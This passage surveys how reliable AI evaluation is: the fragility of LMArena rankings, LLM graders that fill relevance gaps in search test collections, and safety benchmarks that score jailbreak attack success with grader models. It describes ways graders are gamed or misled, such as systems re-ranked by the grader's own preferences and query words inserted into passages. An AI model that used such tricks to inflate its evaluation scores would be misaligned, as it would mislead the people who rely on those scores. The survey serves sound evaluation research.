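*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a ranking settles as comparisons accumulate. Its leaderboard compares eight AI systems that control robots. An evaluator sets a task using objects at hand, runs two anonymous systems on it one after the other, and records which did better and whether each succeeded. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, evaluators at 124 sites made 5,699 comparisons, each on a separate task.

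The main ranking uses the records of success instead of the preferences. Its formula is a relative of Bradley-Terry, with the task in place of the opponent:

P(system p succeeds at task t) = 1 / (1 + exp(d_t − s_p))

where d_t is the difficulty of the task. This allows for the possibility that one system happened to get easier tasks than another.

Nguyen and colleagues drew 200 random subsets of the comparisons at each size and compared the resulting rankings with the one from all 5,699. On average, the rankings agreed on the order of 90% of pairs at about 1,123 comparisons (τ = 0.8) and 95% at about 4,755 (τ = 0.9). Eight systems form 28 pairs, so using about four times as many comparisons reduced the average number of misplaced pairs from roughly three to between one and two. Subsets of the same size still gave noticeably different rankings.

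The 95% figure is inflated because a subset of 4,755 comparisons contains 83% of those behind the full ranking. A stricter test split the sites for each type of robot into two halves with no shared comparisons. Rankings from the two halves agreed on about 85% of pairs for two types of robot but only 59% for a third, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from each half having less data.

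Favouring pairs whose comparison would reduce uncertainty most reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach 90% agreement from roughly 1,000 with uniformly chosen pairs to between 400 and 500.

### Changing the leader with a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change the top model. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change.

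Removing two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, past another version of GPT-4. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. The Bradley-Terry formula gives such losses a low probability, so each has nearly the largest effect possible for a vote between that pair of models. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

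Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes and added new ones. The table gives the number of votes that changed the top model.

| Votes | Total | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, model graders | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena, prompts with images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
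| WebDev Arena, web programming | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench, human voters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

The last three columns come from a search that stopped at 5% of the votes. Both teams' searches take shortcuts and can miss smaller sets of votes that would change the leader. On WebDev Arena, one team changed the leader by removing 18 votes, while the other needed to remove 179. A small number therefore proves that a lead is fragile, but a lead with a large number may be fragile too.

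Adding votes most closely resembles what happens on a leaderboard that is still collecting them. In one version of the test, the researchers chose only which models were compared, and the higher-ranked model always won. Adding nine such votes still changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, presumably by giving the runner-up extra wins over models below it. Real voters would sometimes prefer the lower-ranked model, which would cancel much of this effect.

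MT-bench's ranking was harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters. But it also has only six models, so the average pair of models has about 224 votes instead of 29.

LMArena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire 95% confidence interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. On Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change the group in first place, compared with two to change the single top scorer. Shared ranks can also be less stable. On Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, removing 25 votes changed the group in first place, while changing the single top scorer took 61.

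Most of the ranking barely moved in these tests. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 Chatbot Arena votes they expected to disturb the whole order most, Kendall's τ fell only to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs switched order.

### Why random loss does less damage

Huang and colleagues looked for a pair of votes whose removal would change the leader, out of about 1.65 billion possible pairs among 57,477 votes. If each vote independently had a 1% chance of going missing, the chance of losing both of the votes they found would be 1 in 10,000. Random losses also remove votes both for and against each model, so their effects largely cancel out.

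In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575. The top model stayed first in 77% of the trials. When they removed only 0.1%, it stayed first in 97%. On the other leaderboards they tested, the top model stayed first in every trial that removed a random 1% of votes.

Bootstrap intervals and swap probabilities describe this random variation, but they do not show whether a lead depends on a handful of unusual votes. This dependence matters when something other than chance decides which votes count, such as when an operator filters out suspected spam or a developer organises votes for its own model. The effect of a worst-case removal is a poor guide to how ordinary new votes will affect the ranking.

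### Unequal sampling and withdrawn models

The operator of a leaderboard decides which models to pair and how long each one stays, so votes may not be missing at random. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of two million Chatbot Arena votes and covers 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons on Chatbot Arena, while no model from Reka, a smaller developer, appeared in more than 3.3%. Unequal sampling alone does not necessarily bias Bradley-Terry scores, but if a model appears a tenth as often, the standard error of its score is about three times as large.

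In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience, and that its published policy explains this. Singh and colleagues had found that the sampling rates did not match the policy, and had recommended choosing pairs of models by how uncertain their relative ranking is.

LMArena also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and puts their share at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from what each side counts as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers do not release everything else. The two groups total 38.6%.

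Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, including 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones. The operator officially listed only 47 as withdrawn. A withdrawn model keeps its old votes while visitors' prompts change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of withdrawing a model from a leaderboard, using four invented models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 comparisons mostly used one kind of task, and the next 1,000 mostly used the other. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind but only 20% on the second. If D left halfway through, B kept its early wins over D and avoided most of the losses that would have followed. B and C then ranked higher than when all four models stayed, and A and D ranked lower. Because the win rates are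 invented, the simulation shows that a withdrawal can reorder the remaining models, but not how often this has happened.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a related test on real votes, deleting a model together with all of its votes. Deleting the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data changed the rank of 28 of the other 63 models, in one case by ten places. The test shows how many scores can depend on one shared opponent, but it does not measure the effect of a real withdrawal, which leaves the old votes in place.

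Withdrawals can also break the links between models. In the earlier example, only the votes between C and D connect A with B, and without them no calculation could rank A against B. Singh and colleagues warn that heavy withdrawals could separate groups of models on Chatbot Arena in the same way. In its reply, LMArena does not dispute the simulation and promises to mark retired models clearly.

### Scores that developers do not publish

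Singh and colleagues also found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best score, so the scores missing from the public leaderboard are mostly the lower ones. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

To see how much luck alone could affect scores, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is within the noise, but a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

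The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes dilute the lucky ones. If a developer has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the published score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 votes after its release.

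## Model graders used to label new retrieval results, 2023 to 2026

A search test collection usually gets no new relevance judgments once its assessors have finished, so nobody has judged the documents that only a newer search engine finds. Counting these documents as irrelevant penalises new methods, as the Sabir run showed in 2005. Since 2023, researchers have proposed giving them to a model grader, which reads the query and the document and returns a relevance grade to be used like a human judgment.

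Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, trace the use of model graders to Faggioli and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-3.5 relabel results from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning Track. Ranking the retrieval systems by GPT-3.5's labels and by human labels gave a rank correlation (τ) of 0.86. UMBRELA, an open grader modelled on one that Microsoft uses for Bing, later reached 0.87 to 0.94 on the Deep Learning Tracks from 2019 to 2023. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest the usual threshold of 0.9 as a minimum.

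In those tests the grader labelled every document, so every system's score came from the same grader. When the grader labels only the unjudged documents, which researchers call *holes*, the ranking mixes human and grader labels.

### Filling the holes in human labels

In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) tested whether model graders could replace missing judgments in three years of the Deep Learning Track. They randomly deleted up to 90% of the judgments on relevant passages and had GPT-3.5 or Vicuña-7B, a small open model, replace them. The prompt explained TREC's four relevance grades and gave two examples of each. With 90% deleted, τ with the original ranking was 0.92 to 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 to 0.89 for Vicuña-7B, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when the missing judgments were counted as irrelevant.

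Two features of the test favour the grader. The labels are missing at random, as in Buckley and Voorhees's experiment, rather than concentrated in the results of new systems. Upadhyay and colleagues also deleted labels only for relevant passages, so a grader that calls too many passages relevant had no irrelevant ones to mislabel.

A *leave-one-system-out* test is closer to real use. Like Zobel's 1998 test, it starts by deleting the judgments on documents that only one system returned. The grader then labels those documents, and the analyst ranks all the systems again and counts how many places that system has moved. A stricter version leaves out all of one team's systems at once.

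In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 to label unjudged documents in two TREC collections for conversational search, where the meaning of a query depends on what the user said before. One collection had 28 systems and the other 38. With GPT-3.5's labels, a system moved further from its original rank when more of its top ten documents had been unjudged. With Llama-3.1's labels, systems stayed close to their original ranks regardless of how many of those documents had been unjudged.

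Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3.1's better agreement with humans, but their own figures contradict that. Cohen's κ measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With one example in the prompt, κ with the human labels was only 0.02 to 0.06 for Llama-3.1, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for GPT-3.5. Llama-3.1 agreed well with humans only after fine-tuning on human judgments, and Abbasiantaeb and colleagues did not use the fine-tuned version to fill in missing labels. When each grader relabelled a whole pool, GPT-3.5's best prompt gave a τ of 0.86 on one collection and 0.90 on the other, while Llama-3.1 never exceeded 0.71.

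A grader can therefore do well in the leave-one-system-out test without recognising relevant documents. One possible reason is that most documents found by only one system are irrelevant, so a grader that rejects nearly everything would have little effect on the test result. But it would miss the relevant documents that a new method is supposed to find.

### Why a lenient grader favours the new system

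A table in the same group's paper from a year earlier, *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2024), allows a rough calculation of the effect. GPT-3.5 labelled 917 passages that humans had also judged. It accepted 29% of the passages the humans had rejected and rejected 17% of those they had accepted. It gave the highest grade to 222 passages, while the humans gave it to 23.

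Suppose a new system has five unjudged documents in its top ten, and one of them is relevant. Counting all five as irrelevant makes its precision 0.10 too low. With GPT-3.5's error rates, the grader accepts on average

0.83 · 1 + 0.29 · 4 = 1.99

of the five, which makes precision 0.10 too high. Filling the holes has replaced one error with another of the same size in the opposite direction. With ten unjudged documents, two of them relevant, both errors double. A system that contributed to the pool has neither error, because humans judged all of its top ten.

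If the grader instead labels every document for every system, precision becomes on average

grader's precision = f + (h − f) · P

where P is the precision according to humans, h is the share of relevant documents that the grader accepts, and f is the share of irrelevant documents that it accepts. With h = 0.83 and f = 0.29, a system with a precision of 0.50 scores 0.56, and one with 0.40 scores 0.51. Both scores are too high, but the order is correct. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues accordingly advise relabelling the whole pool with GPT-3.5 when a new system has many holes. The formula also shows a cost, since the gap between the two systems has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.05 and chance can more easily reverse it.

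### Classifiers trained on a few human judgments

An alternative is to keep the human labels and label new results with a model that follows the assessor's standard more closely. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, revived the 2007 proposal by Buttcher and colleagues to train a classifier on the existing judgments. They started with monoT5, a ranking model trained on MS MARCO, and built a separate classifier for each query by training a small set of additional weights on one assessor's judgments.

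They compared these classifiers with five model graders on TREC's 2020 Deep Learning collection. In every case, they kept 256 human judgments per query and filled in the rest automatically. They trained the classifiers on 64 to 256 of those judgments and gave each grader two prompts, with and without eight examples. In the table, ρ is the rank correlation with the fully human ranking, calculated for each query and then averaged. The last column is Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

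| Source of the missing labels | ρ for nDCG@10 | ρ for nDCG@50 | α with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as irrelevant | 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| Model graders | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Classifiers | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.81 to 0.88 |

The classifiers gave rankings closer to the human ranking than the graders did. This advantage was clear when the score covered the first 50 results but uncertain when it covered the first ten. The classifiers trained on 256 judgments significantly outperformed three of the four strongest grader set-ups, but those trained on 128 or 192 outperformed none of them. The graders' size made little difference. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, agreed with humans at least as well as larger models did.

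The 256 judgments were a random sample, which again makes the missing judgments easier to fill in than real gaps. In a separate test, Gienapp and colleagues kept only the judgments on documents from a few randomly chosen systems and treated all other documents as unjudged. With three or four systems and enough training data, the correlation was still about 0.95. This is better evidence, although randomly chosen systems probably include some that resemble those left out. A search engine as unusual as Sabir's would be a harder test.

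The method also needs more human labels than many benchmarks have. Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 judged documents per query, but most MS MARCO questions have only one labelled passage. The 2020 collection also uses MS MARCO passages, on which monoT5 had been trained. On an older TREC collection of news articles, about a quarter to a third of the documents the classifiers accepted were irrelevant.

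### The 2026 study of growing pools

Nelson and colleagues avoided mixed labels by having GPT-4.1 judge the first 100 documents from every system. When a new system arrives, the grader judges only the documents not yet in the pool, and earlier labels stay unchanged. The researchers compared 11 systems: five that match texts by meaning, each using a different embedding model, the same five combined with the word-matching system BM25, and BM25 alone.

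| Dataset | Queries | Human labels per query | ρ | τ | Reversed pairs (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (financial questions) | 648 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 6 |
| TREC-COVID | 50 | 1,327 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | 500 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 5 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial reports) | 536 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 6 |

The correlations compare the grader's ranking by nDCG@10 with the ranking by human labels. Nelson and colleagues report 27 reversals among 220 pairs, although the counts for the individual datasets add up to 29. In the bootstrap, 20 of the 27 fell within the noise of the human labels. They regard the other seven as real disagreements, so they conclude that the method preserves 97% of the orderings.

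That percentage counts all 20 uncertain pairs as successes. Human labels are very sparse on three of the four datasets, so close agreement with them does not show that the grader would agree with complete labels. Only TREC-COVID has extensive human judging, and there the grader disagreed with humans on 12 of 55 pairs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the gap between a general-purpose model and specialist assessors. The dataset has only 50 queries, so noise may also have contributed.

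A second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, relabeled the whole TREC-COVID pool. Its labels differed from GPT-4.1's on 27% of the documents, but the two sets of labels put 89% of the system pairs in the same order. GPT-4.1's labels and the human labels did so for only 78% of the pairs. Agreement between two graders is therefore weak evidence that either would reproduce a human ranking, since both may make the same mistakes.

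Growing the pool step by step reduced labelling because the systems returned many of the same documents. For the four datasets, the grader made about 650,000 judgments instead of the 1.9 million needed to judge each system separately. Nelson and colleagues also used the method to choose a search system for financial news. They compared 62 configurations over four weeks, and the 766,350 judgments cost about $800.

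In the test described earlier, treating one family's unique documents as irrelevant caused a total of 19 reversals in the system rankings, and judging those documents removed all 19. However, the comparison appears to use the grader's own ranking of the full pool as the correct one. If so, restoring the grader's labels would remove the reversals by definition. The test measures the effect of leaving documents unjudged, but not whether the grader judged them correctly.

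### How added labels can reverse an average

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, labels found through a new system can reverse the order of two older ones, as the earlier example of systems X and Y showed. A formula explains why. Let x and y be the numbers of relevant documents that X and Y found for a query, R the number known for that query, and Q the number of queries. The difference in mean recall is

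mean recall of X − mean recall of Y = (1/Q) · Σ (x − y)/R

Relevant documents that neither X nor Y found increase R without changing x or y, so the same system still wins each query, but its win counts for less.

In the example, X found the only known relevant document for query 1 and Y found one of two for query 2, so the difference was

½ · (1/1 − 1/2) = 0.25

Three more relevant documents for query 1 raised R from 1 to 4 on that query, and the difference became

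½ · (1/4 − 1/2) = −0.125

The new labels reduced the weight of X's win to a quarter.

Precision at a fixed rank cannot change in this way because it depends only on the documents the system returned, whereas average precision can because it also depends on R, the number of documents known to be relevant. nDCG@10 divides by the score of the best possible top ten, which stops changing once a query has ten known documents with the highest grade. Reversals should therefore become less likely as the pool grows.

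The table gives the pairs of systems that changed order in nDCG@10 when Nelson and colleagues added their systems in 500 random orders. No pairs changed order on Natural Questions or TREC-COVID.

| Dataset | Pair that changed order | Share of the 500 orders | Final difference in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | Nomic v1.5 / Titan v2 with BM25 | 53.8% | 0.000014 |
| FiQA | Nomic v1.5 with BM25 / Nomic v2 with BM25 | 2.4% | 0.00012 |
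| FinRAGBench-V | OpenAI's large model / Titan v2 | 1.4% | 0.00059 |

The first row is less serious than it looks because it compares two systems that no practical evaluation could separate. In these data, reversals caused by averaging mattered far less than differences between grader and human labels. The test covered only nDCG@10, and this finding may not hold for recall, whose divisor grows with every relevant document found.

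### Graders that overrate relevance

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters label passages from two years of TREC's Deep Learning Track. On TREC's four-grade scale, the models gave 45 to 67% of the passages a higher grade than humans had, and 5 to 12% a lower one. Asking the models only whether a passage was relevant reduced the problem, but they still overrated passages more often than they underrated them.

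When the models wrongly accepted a passage, they assigned their label an average probability of at least 87%, about as high as when they correctly accepted one. An analyst who sent only low-confidence labels to a human would therefore miss many of the mistakes.

Yu and colleagues also altered irrelevant passages to find out what caused grading errors. Inserting the query at the start led Gemma to give most of these passages the highest grade, but affected Mistral and Qwen less. Shortening passages without changing their meaning lowered the grades from all four models. Such errors may favour search systems that return long passages or passages containing the user's exact words. The study does not measure the effect on a ranking, and larger graders may be less prone to these errors.

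### Results that depend on the metric

In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared model graders with four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, using the court's Portuguese-language legal documents. The auditors judged 812 query-document pairs for 46 queries, and the average of their grades served as the reference. Three models, each with two prompts, relabelled the same pairs. The table gives τ between the ranking of 15 search systems from each set of model labels and the ranking from the reference grades.

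| Metric | Six model graders | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.92 |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that analysts can use model graders to compare systems by nDCG@10 or MRR, but should avoid them for precision and recall. Precision gives a document in tenth place as much weight as one in first place, so one wrong label changes a query's score by 0.10. All 15 systems had an average precision between 0.14 and 0.19, so small labeling errors could change their ranking.

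The warning applies more strongly to some collections than to others. On FiQA and FinRAGBench-V, Nelson and colleagues found slightly better agreement for precision at 10 than for nDCG@10. On Natural Questions, the grader's ranking had a τ of 0.82 for nDCG@10 but only 0.60 for recall at 100. Good agreement on one metric is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on another, and an analyst should check agreement on the metric used for the ranking.

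In the Portuguese study, the grader with the smallest average error against the human labels was also the worst at ranking systems by nDCG@10. That grader, DeepSeek-V3.2 with the simpler prompt, had a τ of 0.81, the lowest of the six.

Several graders came closer to the reference than individual experts did. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this may justify using a grader when only one human is available. But the two experts with the lowest τ for nDCG@10 and recall had left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, which may explain part of the difference.

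### The dispute over replacing human assessors

A group including Upadhyay and Lin analyzed TREC's 2024 results and concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual judgments for ranking systems. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz reject this in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. As described earlier, the overall τ of 0.89 was partly due to weak systems that any labels would rank last. Among the 20 best systems by human labels, τ was only 0.51, which means UMBRELA's labels reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of systems. Humans had judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the disagreement.

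Clarke and Dietz's main objection would remain even if model graders agreed perfectly with people. A model grader and a search engine both predict whether a document is relevant, so a developer can build the grader into the engine and sort the results by its grades. If the same grader then evaluates the engine, the engine can get a perfect score even when people find faults in its results, because the ranking and the score come from the same grades. Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can set the standard for usefulness, because search systems exist to serve people.

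In 2024, a University of Waterloo team submitted a run to TREC to test whether a system could raise its rank by using a model grader to order its results. The team pooled documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by the model's preferences. The run ranked fifth under labels from UMBRELA, a model grader, and 28th under human labels. Its prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a developer can benefit without an exact copy of the grader.

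Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every participant re-ranked its results with UMBRELA's labels. Among the top 60 systems, τ between the grader's ranking and the human one fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five, it was −0.40, which means seven of the ten pairs were reversed. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on the grader's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels.

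Some of this drop probably also occurs because sorting everyone's results by the same labels makes the systems more alike, and the order of very similar systems is hard to reproduce with any labels. The inflated scores are harder to explain this way. Humans did judge the results to be better when systems used the grader, so even developers who don't want to cheat have a good reason to use it.

### Whether the bias is the same for every system

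Supporters of graders reply that leniency does no harm to a ranking if it affects all systems equally. Nelson and colleagues make this argument, and the earlier formula supports it. If h and f are the same for every system and h is larger than f, a system with higher human precision gets a higher expected score from the grader.

The ranking can change if h, the share of relevant documents the grader accepts, or f, the share of irrelevant documents it accepts, differs between systems. Suppose system A has a true precision of 0.50 and system B has 0.45. If h is 0.83 and f is 0.29 for both, the grader's labels give A a precision of 0.56 and B 0.53. But if the grader accepts 40% of B's irrelevant documents, perhaps because they repeat the user's words, B scores 0.59 and ranks above A.

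Nelson and colleagues describe the bias in their data as approximately uniform, but their figures for individual systems vary widely. When the grader favours one system more than another, the less favoured system needs a minimum lead on human labels to stay ahead under the grader. The last column below shows that lead relative to the other system's score.

| Dataset | Smallest change in nDCG@10 | Largest change | Lead needed |
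|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | +29.1% (Cohere v4) | +74.1% (BM25) | 35% |
| TREC-COVID | −17.5% (Cohere v4) | +8.5% (Nomic v2) | 32% |
| Natural Questions | +1.9% (Nomic v2) | +46.4% (BM25) | 44% |
| FinRAGBench-V | +29.2% (Cohere v4 with BM25) | +75.8% (OpenAI's large model) | 36% |

These are the extreme pairs, and most systems differed less. Some of the variation may also come from the grader correctly accepting documents that the sparse human labels had missed. BM25 gained most on two datasets, which would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that matching words mislead graders. However, it gained less than average on FinRAGBench-V.

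On this dataset, the system with the largest gain used OpenAI's large embedding model. Nelson and colleagues report that the disagreements noise could not explain were concentrated in systems using this model. Uneven bias thus coincided with reversals, though the overall ranking still had a ρ of 0.91.

None of their 11 systems used a language model to re-rank results, so the study does not test the case that worries Clarke and Dietz most. The Waterloo run's 23-place difference is direct evidence that a grader can strongly favour one system while ranking most of the others reasonably well. An analyst comparing such a system with an ordinary one needs human labels on a random sample of both systems' results to estimate h and f for each, because a high τ across older systems does not provide those values for a new one.

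## Safety benchmarks whose graders are only partly checked by humans, 2024 to 2026

Safety benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful output. Many use *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and rank models by attack success rate, where lower is better. Researchers send the same requests to every model, and a grader model labels each output harmful or harmless. People then label some of the outputs, and the researchers report how often the grader agreed with them, but the ranking still relies on the grader's labels.

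Humans usually check only a small share of the outputs. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten widely used models on 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, and 27 local models on the prompts for their own country. Humans checked 700 of the roughly 57,000 resulting outputs.

### Outputs that end without a verdict

Some outputs never get a label. The tested model may time out, return nothing, or receive a prompt longer than it can process. The grader may decline to answer, since many graders are chat models trained to avoid harmful material. It may also reply in a form the scoring program cannot read, such as a paragraph where the program expects a number. *Beyond Consensus* found that graders failed on nearly a tenth of outputs in its study.

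When a grader declines to rate an output or gives an unreadable reply, the researchers have to count the output as harmful, count it as harmless or leave it out. Sometimes their software does one of these without their noticing. If a program counts an output as harmful only when it finds the highest rating in the grader's reply, it counts an output with a declined or unreadable rating as harmless. If the grader declines mainly on the worst outputs, the models that produce most of them would then look safer than they are.

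Choi and colleagues excluded failed runs, which made up only 167 of the 12,150 local-model outputs (1.4%). Sixteen of the 27 models had no failed runs, but the French model CroissantLLM lost 100 of its 450 outputs, nearly all because the prompt was too long for it. On the other 350 prompts, 28 attacks succeeded.

| How CroissantLLM's 100 failed runs are treated | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 28/350 = 8.0% |
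| Counted as failed attacks | 28/450 = 6.2% |
| Counted as successful attacks | 128/450 = 28.4% |

CroissantLLM has the lowest rate of the local models, at 8.0%. If its rate were 28.4%, it would fall behind three others that scored between 17.6% and 24.2%, unless their own failed runs changed their rates too. The comparison is rough in any case, because each country has its own prompts.

The right treatment of these runs depends on the purpose. A company deploying CroissantLLM with the same length limit could reasonably count them as failed attacks, because a model that cannot process a prompt cannot produce a harmful response to it. Leaving them out assumes that the long prompts would have worked as often as the short ones. Choi and colleagues repeated one analysis with all failures counted as successes. The correlation it measured across the local models barely changed, but the analysis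 did not examine the models' order.

Irrelevant or incoherent replies raise a similar problem. Choi and colleagues count them as failed attacks but also report them separately, because a model that answers with nonsense has not detected the danger. The table gives their figures for the seven local models with the lowest attack success rates. The last column shows the success rate when these replies are excluded.

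| Model | Attack success | Incoherent or irrelevant | Refused | Success among the other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Teuken-7B | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Kumru-2B | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Param2-17B | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| SOLAR-100B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 48% |
| Iberian-7B | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 45% |
| Sarvam-105B | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |

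Param2 drops from fourth to last, and Sarvam-105B rises from last to third. Param2 almost never refused. Its attack success rate was moderate because it gave no usable reply to nearly three quarters of the prompts, and a version that understood them better might well do more harm.

### The Coin Flip audit

Human checks can also be selective. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, has 6,642 human labels, far more than most benchmarks. The audit used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to test several kinds of attack on four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. A first grader, StrongREJECT, scored every output, and humans labelled only those it had flagged as harmful.

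The team chose this design to save money. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelers given a random sample would mostly have confirmed that refusals are harmless.

Labellers scored each output from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked in practice. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired others to label the remaining 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them on whether an output was harmful in 95% of cases.

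The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are evidently swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts appear to be labeled correctly, because the paper also states that there were fewer outputs at each higher score. Scores 3, 4 and 5 can therefore cover at most 60% of the outputs, which rules out 78% being harmful. By the human labels, then, only about 22% of the first grader's flags were correct.

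The team next tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's classifier. It used 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was 57% in one passage of the paper and 53% in another.

The graders' accuracy depended on which model had written the output. When requests were undisguised, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs to 58% on those of the larger Gemma. Averaged over graders and attacks, the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge.

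A stricter or more lenient threshold would not have helped much. When JailJudge graded Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the probability that it scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. A grader that scored at random would get 0.5.

Accuracy also varied between categories of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and disinformation, and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the graders did best raised average accuracy to 70%. The team warns that benchmarks may favour harms that graders recognise easily. This could affect rankings, since a model that produces subtle propaganda may look safer than one that produces the same amount of explicit violence.

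The coin-flip comparison in the title holds only for this selection of outputs. Every harmless output in the set had already misled one grader, and the set contains few of the easy refusals that fill most benchmarks. Graders also tend to make the same mistakes. Each of the four did considerably worse than usual on outputs that the other three had misjudged. Their accuracy over all outputs is probably much higher than 57%. But the selection does not account for the large share of false flags or the difference between models.

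The team estimated the effect on attack success rates by multiplying each rate by the grader's *precision*, here the share of its flags that are correct. On Gemma-3-1B, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. This reversal concerns attacks, not models, but model rankings could also reverse if a grader's precision differs between models.

False flags do more damage when a benchmark makes many attempts per request and counts the request as a success if the grader flags any of them. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful and the grader wrongly flags a share f of its outputs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N attempts is

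1 − (1 − f)^N

If a grader wrongly flags 1% of a harmless model's outputs, the model's attack success rate over 100 attempts is 63%. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of another harmless model's outputs, that model's rate is 39%, so a half-point difference in grader error puts the two models 24 points apart. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, collecting five flagged outputs instead of one raises the chance that at least one is harmful from 22% to 71%. The true gain is probably smaller because outputs for the same request resemble one another.

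### Harm that the grader missed

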